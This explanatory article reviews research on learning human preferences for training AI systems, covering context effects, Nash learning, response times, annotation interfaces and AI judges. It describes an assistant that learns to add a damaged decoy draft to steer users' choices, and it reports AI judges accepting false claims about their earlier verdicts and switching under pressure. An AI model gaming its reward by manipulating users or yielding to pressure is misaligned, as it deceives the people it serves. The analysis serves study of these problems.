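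Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no answer key, so the judge's idea of bias becomes the standard. Suppose an annotator prefers the more cautious of two investment plans. The judge may dismiss this as an irrational fear of losses, but some people would accept lower returns to avoid a loss even after careful thought. People also disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people gave different answers to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

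Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational. This is a good defence for the Linda problem, where the popular answer breaks a law of probability. It is weaker for context effects, because researchers still disagree about whether these are errors.

### Scores that depend on the menu

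A model can let an option's score change with the menu instead of discounting some choices. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) proposes a model in which an option's score is in effect a base score plus an adjustment for each other option on the menu. The logit formula then turns these scores into probabilities.

This model can fit the pet lovers' choices. If "dog", "cat" and "feline" each have a base score of 0, and "cat" and "feline" each lower the other's score by ln 2 (about 0.69), the model gives the right shares on the full menu and still splits every menu of two evenly. The model can also represent an attraction effect that violates regularity, by letting a decoy raise the target's score.

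The extra flexibility means there are more numbers to estimate. With ten options, a logit model has 9, this model has 89, and a model that allowed any pattern of choices on every menu would have 4,097.

Seshadri and colleagues tested the model on surveys of how people in the San Francisco area travelled to work and to the shops. They found strong evidence against IIA (p = 10⁻⁷). Their model also predicted new choices better than the logit model or a mixture of logit models, which allows for groups with different tastes. But nobody assigned the menus at random. People who can't drive to work probably differ in other ways from those who can, so part of the apparent effect of the menu may come from differences between the people who see each one.

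They also prove that choices from menus of a single size, such as only pairs or only menus of four, can't determine the adjustments without further assumptions. Choices from all menus of two different sizes are enough, as long as at least one size is neither two nor the total number of options.

A separate adjustment for every pair of options would be of little use for AI responses, since most responses appear in the data only once or a few times. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to calculate the adjustments from the options' features, so it can handle options it hasn't seen before. Developers can limit the network to the separate effect of each other option, or let it include the joint effects of two or more. The compromise effect is naturally a joint effect, because an option is in the middle only if there is another on each side. For the shopping trips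 in San Francisco, a version limited to the joint effects of two options fitted the choices almost as well as one with no limit.

Zhang and colleagues also used 81,086 records of how people travelled in London. On average (using the geometric mean), the logit model gave the option people chose a probability of 42%, a neural network without context effects gave it 51%, and DeepHalo gave it 53%. So most of DeepHalo's improvement over the logit model seems to come from making better use of information about the journey and the traveller, not from context effects. They also tested DeepHalo on hotel bookings and made-up choices between soft drinks, but not on AI responses.

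### Training without scores

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces scores with a preference model that takes two responses as input and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. The model can represent cyclic preferences because its predictions don't have to fit a ranking.

Without scores, however, the training algorithm has no number to maximise. Munos and colleagues therefore treat training as a game between two language models, in which the model whose response people prefer wins. They aim for a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing its strategy. No rival can beat a model at this equilibrium more than half the time.

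Suppose 36 annotators rank the brief, thorough and reassuring medical answers as Ana does, 32 as Ben does and 32 as Chloe does. The brief answer beats the thorough one by 68 to 32, the thorough one beats the reassuring one by 68 to 32, and the reassuring one beats the brief one by 64 to 36. The Bradley–Terry model gives the brief answer the highest score. A language model that maximises this score always gives the brief answer, although 64% of the annotators prefer the reassuring one. At the equilibrium, the language model gives the brief and reassuring answers 36% of the time each and the thorough one 28% of the time, and no other mixture of answers would beat this one more than half the time.

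The equilibrium is also more stable. If four people switch from Ana's ranking to Ben's, the top score moves from the brief answer to the thorough one, so the first language model changes its answer completely. The same switch changes the equilibrium probabilities by at most 8 percentage points.

If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium is to give that response every time. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, the equilibrium would put the best answer first in Xing's painkiller example. But it also lets a 51% majority decide every answer, unless the penalty on drift preserves some variety. Munos and colleagues say that the equilibrium reflects the diversity of human preferences better than a reward model does, which is true when the majorities form a cycle, but not in general. The method also doesn't remove bias. If annotators choose long answers without reading them, the equilibrium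 will favour long answers.

The method looks for the equilibrium by having the current language model write one response and an opponent, which is a blend of the current model and the starting model, write another. The preference model estimates the first response's chance of winning. Apart from the effect of the penalty on drift, training makes that response more likely if its chance is above a half and less likely if it is below. Munos and colleagues prove that a simplified version of this method converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty, whereas some standard methods can cycle around it without converging.

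Munos and colleagues tested the approach by training language models to summarise Reddit posts, using PaLM 2, an older Google model, to judge the results. Their best version beat a model trained with standard RLHF 60% of the time. A version trained only against itself won 49% of the time, and one trained only against the starting model won 15%. They say they meant to show that the method works in practice, not that it is better than standard training. The comparison also depends on the quality of the preference model and the reward model, which they trained separately.

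Huang and colleagues combine ordinary scores with a term for cycles, and have since proposed a version in which the game changes during training. In round t, they multiply the difference in scores by 1 + λ/√t and the cycle term by 1 − λ/√t, so the language model learns the overall ranking before the cycles. On a set of difficult questions judged by a GPT model, their method had a win rate of 46.8%, compared with 40.9% for training guided by a Bradley–Terry model. But they set λ to 1 and trained for three rounds, so the multipliers were 2 and 0 in the first round and about 1.58 and 0.42 in the last. The cycle term never reached half its normal weight, and some of the gain may come from the extra weight on ordinary scores.

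### Which menu should count?

If people's preferences depend on which options they compare, developers have to decide which comparisons matter. Nash learning trains a model to produce responses that win side-by-side comparisons, but a chatbot usually shows one response at a time. A response might win because it looks more impressive than the one beside it, yet be no more useful to someone reading it alone.

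A developer who fits a menu-dependent model, drops the adjustments and trains on the base scores relies on a normative assumption about which part of a choice reflects what people want. The assumption is needed because no choice reveals a base score separately from the adjustments, since even the smallest menu has two options and each may affect how the other looks. Zhang and colleagues point out that choices determine only certain combinations of base scores and adjustments.

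Some preferences can't be defined apart from the menu. Seshadri and colleagues also studied people who saw three nature photographs and picked the one least like the other two. A beach is the right choice beside two mountains but not beside a mountain and another beach, so it makes no sense to ask how good the beach photograph is on its own. The diner who never orders the most expensive dish has a similar preference. To serve such people, an algorithm has to learn how they choose from the menus they will face. An assistant that offers three drafts of an email might need to do this, but a chatbot that sends one reply doesn't.

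Modelling context effects becomes risky when the AI system also chooses which options people see. If developers reward an assistant whenever the user picks the draft it ranks highest, it can learn to add a damaged copy of that draft as a decoy, and an accurate model of context effects would help it find the most effective decoy. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar problem in advertising, where a system shows people manipulative adverts and then infers from their purchases that they really like the products. A model of context effects may help developers interpret past choices, but its predictions are a poor reward for a system that controls the options.

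## Does asking people differently give better data?

An algorithm can't recover what people want from their choices without making assumptions about how they choose. Developers can also change how they collect these choices, by training annotators, rewording the question, recording how long each choice takes, or redesigning the screen so that important differences are easier to see. Some of these changes help, but a change can also make choices fit a model better without making them better evidence of what people want.

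### Teaching people to fit the model

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can learn to choose the way an algorithm assumes they do. Participants played a game in which a vehicle loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for every coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short paths through the game. Everyone learned the same scoring rules, so the researchers knew what each path was worth.

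The standard model assumes that people add up the points in each path, while the regret model assumes that they judge how far each path falls short of the best possible play. The standard model can therefore predict that people will prefer a path that picks up coins but moves away from the goal, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer one that heads straight there.

The researchers tried to steer some groups towards each model and compared them with a control group. The table shows whether the steered groups' choices fitted the intended model significantly better than the control group's did.

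| What the researchers did | People per group | Steering towards the standard model | Steering towards the regret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each path's points or regret on the screen | 39 to 43 | Better fit | Better fit |
| Taught people to calculate points or regret | 10 | Better fit | Better fit |
| Taught them in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Better fit | No clear change |
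| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly better fit | No clear change |

The control group in the last experiment answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Rewording a question takes almost no effort, but its effect is hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would think about where the vehicle was likely to end up. The clearest effect was an unintended shift towards the regret model.

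Most of these groups were tiny, and the significance tests compared individual choices rather than people. One person's choices tend to be similar, so the evidence is probably weaker than the tests suggest. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think the training in regret failed to carry over to the second game because calculating regret tired people out. The control group's choices were also already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

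### Measuring preferences or shaping them?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they try to change only how people turn their values into choices, not the values themselves. This is believable in the game, where the researchers supplied the values. Nobody gives annotators a list of points for AI responses, so it is much harder to tell whether new instructions helped them express a preference or gave them a different one.

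Choices that fit a model better also don't always produce a better reward function. Teaching people to add up points made their choices fit the standard model better, but the reward functions learned from those choices guided the vehicle worse than those learned from the control group's. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the standard model, which can't always identify the right reward function from such choices. If a model is wrong about what people base their choices on, teaching them to choose as it predicts hides a mismatch that could have revealed the error.

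If a developer wants to know which answer is more accurate, it is better to ask people that than to ask which answer they like. Choosing a question because its answers suit the algorithm is riskier. As a safeguard, the developer could show people the choices they made under each wording and ask which they stand by.

These experiments matter more for AI agents than for chatbots, since the two models agree about complete answers to the same prompt.

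### What annotators think an agent can do

A short road along a cliff is a good choice for an excellent driver but a terrible one for a poor driver. So when people compare two clips of a self-driving car, their choice may depend on how well they expect the car to drive after training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated driving in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*.

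One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. The researchers recruited 259 people and, after attention checks, analysed data from 46 people in each group.

People who had seen the crash chose caution more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If you picked one person at random from each of these groups, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 66% of the time, ignoring ties. The group that watched nothing didn't differ significantly from either. The analysis included only answers that people felt extremely confident about. The videos could have affected which answers those were, so the comparison is less reliable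 than random assignment would normally make it.

Dandekar and colleagues argue that annotators should take an agent's limits into account in their choices. In a simulation, an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. When half its moves were random, it scored −7.4 on average if the simulated annotators expected this and −8.5 if they expected perfect play. When none of its moves were random, it scored 3.5 with annotators who expected half to be random and 7.9 with those who expected perfect play. But accurate beliefs weren't always best, since an agent that made a tenth of its moves at random did better with annotators who expected none.

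The researchers suggest showing annotators typical examples of what the agent currently does. An annotator who has watched a coding agent delete the wrong files may reasonably prefer that it ask before deleting anything. The researchers distinguish this from manipulation, in which a developer hides the agent's failures to get the labels it wants. This distinction seems right, since accurate information about the agent helps people make better judgments of their own.

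### What response times add

Annotators already take some amount of time over each choice, and recording it asks nothing more of them. In theories where evidence builds up to a threshold, the time can help explain why people are divided. Let v be how fast evidence builds up in favour of the better response, and a the threshold at which the person decides. In the simplest version, with a standard amount of random noise,

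log odds of the better response = 2 × a × v

average time = a × tanh(a × v) / v,

where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Two very different situations can produce the same choices:

| | Threshold (a) | Speed of evidence (v) | Share choosing the better response | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quick look at a clear difference | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| A long look at a faint difference | 2 | 0.25 | 73% | 3.70 |

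The units of time are arbitrary, but the second choice takes 16 times as long as the first. One can work out both a and v from the choices and times together, but only their product from the choices alone.

Xing measured how much information response time adds in the 31,854 choices between tilted bars. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about how much better it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

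That is 350 times as much information as the choice carried, but it is still only about as much as you gain when predicting a coin toss if you know that the coin lands heads 61% of the time instead of 50%. A developer would need many response times to learn anything precise.

Xing suggests that response times could help separate answers of similar value from answers whose difference people have failed to detect. In the bar experiment, though, people could see the difference if they looked. An annotator who never notices the wrong dose in a medical answer gathers no evidence about it, and may take just as long as someone comparing two equally good answers. Response times can help show whether an annotator rushed or had only weak evidence, but they probably can't show whether two answers are equally good or everyone missed an error in one of them.

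### Training reward models on response times

Response times should be most useful when nearly everyone agrees. If 99.75% of people prefer A to B and 99.995% prefer C to D, a developer would need thousands of labels to tell these rates apart. But in the model above, with the same threshold, the second choice takes 40% less time on average. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) use response times to estimate the difference in score between two options, which they treat as the speed of evidence. If the threshold is 1 and choices count as +1 for A and −1 for B, this speed equals the average choice divided by the average time.

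Most pairs have only one label, so the method has to predict the average response time from similar pairs. Sawarni and colleagues designed their loss so that small errors in this prediction barely affect the scores. They tested it on a public dataset of AI-generated images, where it recovered the scores more accurately than standard training did. But they simulated both the choices and the times using the same theory that the method assumes, so the test shows what response times could add if that theory describes people accurately.

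*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to address a different problem, which is that votes don't record how much people care. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A by 0.5 and 30% prefer B by 2. If everyone has a threshold of 1, A gets 52% of the votes, even though the average preference favors B by 0.25. The people who prefer B decide in about half the time the others take. Echenique and colleagues give each choice a weight that depends on how long it took, and prove that the weighted average approaches the true average preference. This works even if each annotator makes only one choice, anonymously.

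The method was tested on 13,793 real choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. It scored about 0.998 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the average person's preferences, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for the Bradley–Terry model. The improvement was consistent but small, because the Bradley–Terry model was already close to a perfect match.

The proof requires everyone to have the same threshold, which seems unlikely for annotators. If some are simply hasty, the method will treat them as people with strong feelings and give their votes more weight. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also assumes a common threshold. It argues that a model can't always adapt to new people from examples of their choices alone, but can if the examples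 include response times.

The time people take to choose between AI responses has been less helpful so far. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models to give larger score differences to pairs that an annotator had judged faster. It compared times only within the same annotator's work, so that a fast reader wouldn't seem to have stronger preferences than a slow one. With simulated times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as standard training. It did poorly with real times from MultiPref, a public dataset labelled by 227 people, probably because the annotators had also explained and categorised their choices, which obscured how long the choices took.

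### Watching people read

Other signals may reveal more than total time. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tracked the mouse movements of 59 people as they read AI responses, and used webcams to estimate where they were looking. Models given only the text predicted which of two responses people preferred about 55% of the time. Adding the mouse and eye data raised their accuracy to 64%. Mouse movements helped more overall, partly because people have to scroll through long responses, while eye movements mattered more for short ones.

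The 64% may be too high because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the choices they later used to test the model. They also found that training on the predicted preferences nearly tripled the improvement in response quality across eight language models, which is better evidence that the signals are useful.

But predicting a choice doesn't show whether it was a good one. People tend to look longer at what they choose, as they did with the tilted bars, and this may reflect habit or the page layout. A model that uses such data can also get better at predicting people's biases. People also give up much more privacy with webcam tracking than with a timer.

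### Repeated questions and ties

Repeating some questions is a simple way to find out how reliable annotators are. If annotators change their answers 20% of the time, 400 repeated questions are enough to estimate that rate to within about four percentage points. In a project with 10,000 comparisons, that adds only 4% to the labelling work. The repeats should come much later than the originals, or people may just remember what they said.

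Repeating a question can show whether it needs more labels or clearer instructions. Xing showed that extra labels can't distinguish a small difference from a large one that people miss, so repeats are less useful for working out why people are divided.

Asking several people the same question has clearer benefits. MultiPref has four labels for each pair, and Kaufmann and colleagues also trained their reward model to give larger score differences to pairs on which the annotators agreed. This method raised the model's score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over standard training, and matched the standard score with about 30% fewer pairs. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. But collecting four labels takes four times the work, and the experiment doesn't show whether labeling four times as many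 pairs once each would have been better.

Another option is to let people decline to choose. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes an early interface for comparing video clips that had one key for a tie and another for "can't tell". Two equally good pancake recipes are a tie, but someone comparing two answers about a medicine's dose without knowing the correct one can't tell which is better. If both cases are recorded as random choices, the reward model can't distinguish them.

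Developers then have to decide how to count ties and "can't tell" answers. Suppose 40 annotators choose A, 20 choose B and 40 call it a tie. If developers drop the ties, A wins 67% of the time. If they count each tie as half a win for both responses, A wins 60%. Counting ties makes the difference look smaller than dropping them does, as happened with the Chatbot Arena votes. Counting "can't tell" as a tie would be worse, because it treats ignorance as evidence that the responses are equally good. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded "can't tell" answers.

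Letting people decline to choose should reduce arbitrary choices, but it also gives tired annotators an easy way to avoid reading. It doesn't help those who miss an error without realising it, because they will confidently report a tie. None of these studies compares reward models trained with and without the option, so the argument for it is mostly common sense.

### Breaking responses into claims

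Redesigning the screen could help people notice errors they would otherwise miss. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an interface in which an AI model splits each response into separate claims and links those about the same subject. The interface fades claims that seem less relevant to the question, and annotators can switch back to the full text. If two medical answers recommend different doses, the doses can appear next to each other instead of in separate paragraphs. In Xing's terms, this raises sensitivity to important differences.

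In a study with 160 people, the interface raised accuracy by an average of 5% and added 18 seconds to each comparison, or 50 hours over 10,000 comparisons. A separate technical evaluation suggested that breaking up the text helps most when people are unsure.

Whether the interface is worthwhile depends on how long an ordinary comparison takes. Suppose the interface raises accuracy from 70% to 75%. With ordinary comparisons, a developer would need about 70% more labels to get equally reliable majorities. The interface therefore saves time if an ordinary comparison takes more than about 26 seconds. This calculation leaves out the interface's main advantage, that it may help people catch errors that no number of careless labels would correct.

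If the interface's AI model leaves out a claim or fades an important one, many annotators may miss the same claim. A list of claims is also a poor way to judge tone, humour or how well an explanation fits together. The interface seems best suited to long factual answers, ideally with some annotators reading the originals as a check.

### Do AI judges avoid the problem?

AI judges have their own inconsistencies, even though they don't get tired and can read every word. Wu ran a version of the swapped-choice experiment on fifteen language models, most of them now well behind the best. Each model chose between two responses and gave its reasons. Wu then told the model it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate.

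Nine of the models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. The low rates depended partly on the models having their earlier reasons available. When Wu had them give only their choice at first, four of the fifteen became significantly more likely to accept the false claim. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still nearly always detected the false claim.

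This doesn't show that the better models have steadier preferences than people. The models could reread the whole conversation, whereas the people in Wu's study saw only one response and had to remember which they had picked. When Wu correctly stated the models' choices but pressed them to switch, they did so at a median rate of 91%. An ordinary AI judge answers once and nobody argues with it, so this weakness matters mainly when judges discuss their verdicts with users or other models.

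AI judges' choices can also depend on which other options they are shown. In 2024, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured job candidates who were shown alongside a decoy, but those models are now mostly of historical interest. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* provides newer and more careful evidence. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, then sent 299,463 requests to Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option on a list. Most tasks involved working out what a customer wanted from a short message.

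Adding one option typically shifted the log odds between the right answer and its closest rival by 0.20 to 0.52, beyond the random variation between identical requests. That would turn a 50/50 split between the two answers into a split of between 55/45 and 63/37. Even an option from an unrelated subject, which got at most 0.1% of the probability, shifted the odds. With 255 options, the typical shift was about 1, which would turn a 50/50 split into 73/27.

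Some violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) are sensible because they make the probabilities better. When the researchers added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the right answer's average probability fell only from 66% to 64%. A model that satisfied IIA would have cut it to about 49%, just as a logit model predicts fewer votes for "dog" when "feline" is added as an option alongside "cat".

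The researchers also tried asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option. This almost eliminated the shifts, but Jev then picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often, apparently because comparing the options had helped it choose.

Jev was sorting messages into categories, so AI judges that decide which of two essays is better may behave differently. But AI judges are much easier to check than people. All those requests cost $6.79, so a developer can afford to repeat questions, add decoys and change the wording before relying on an AI judge for labels.
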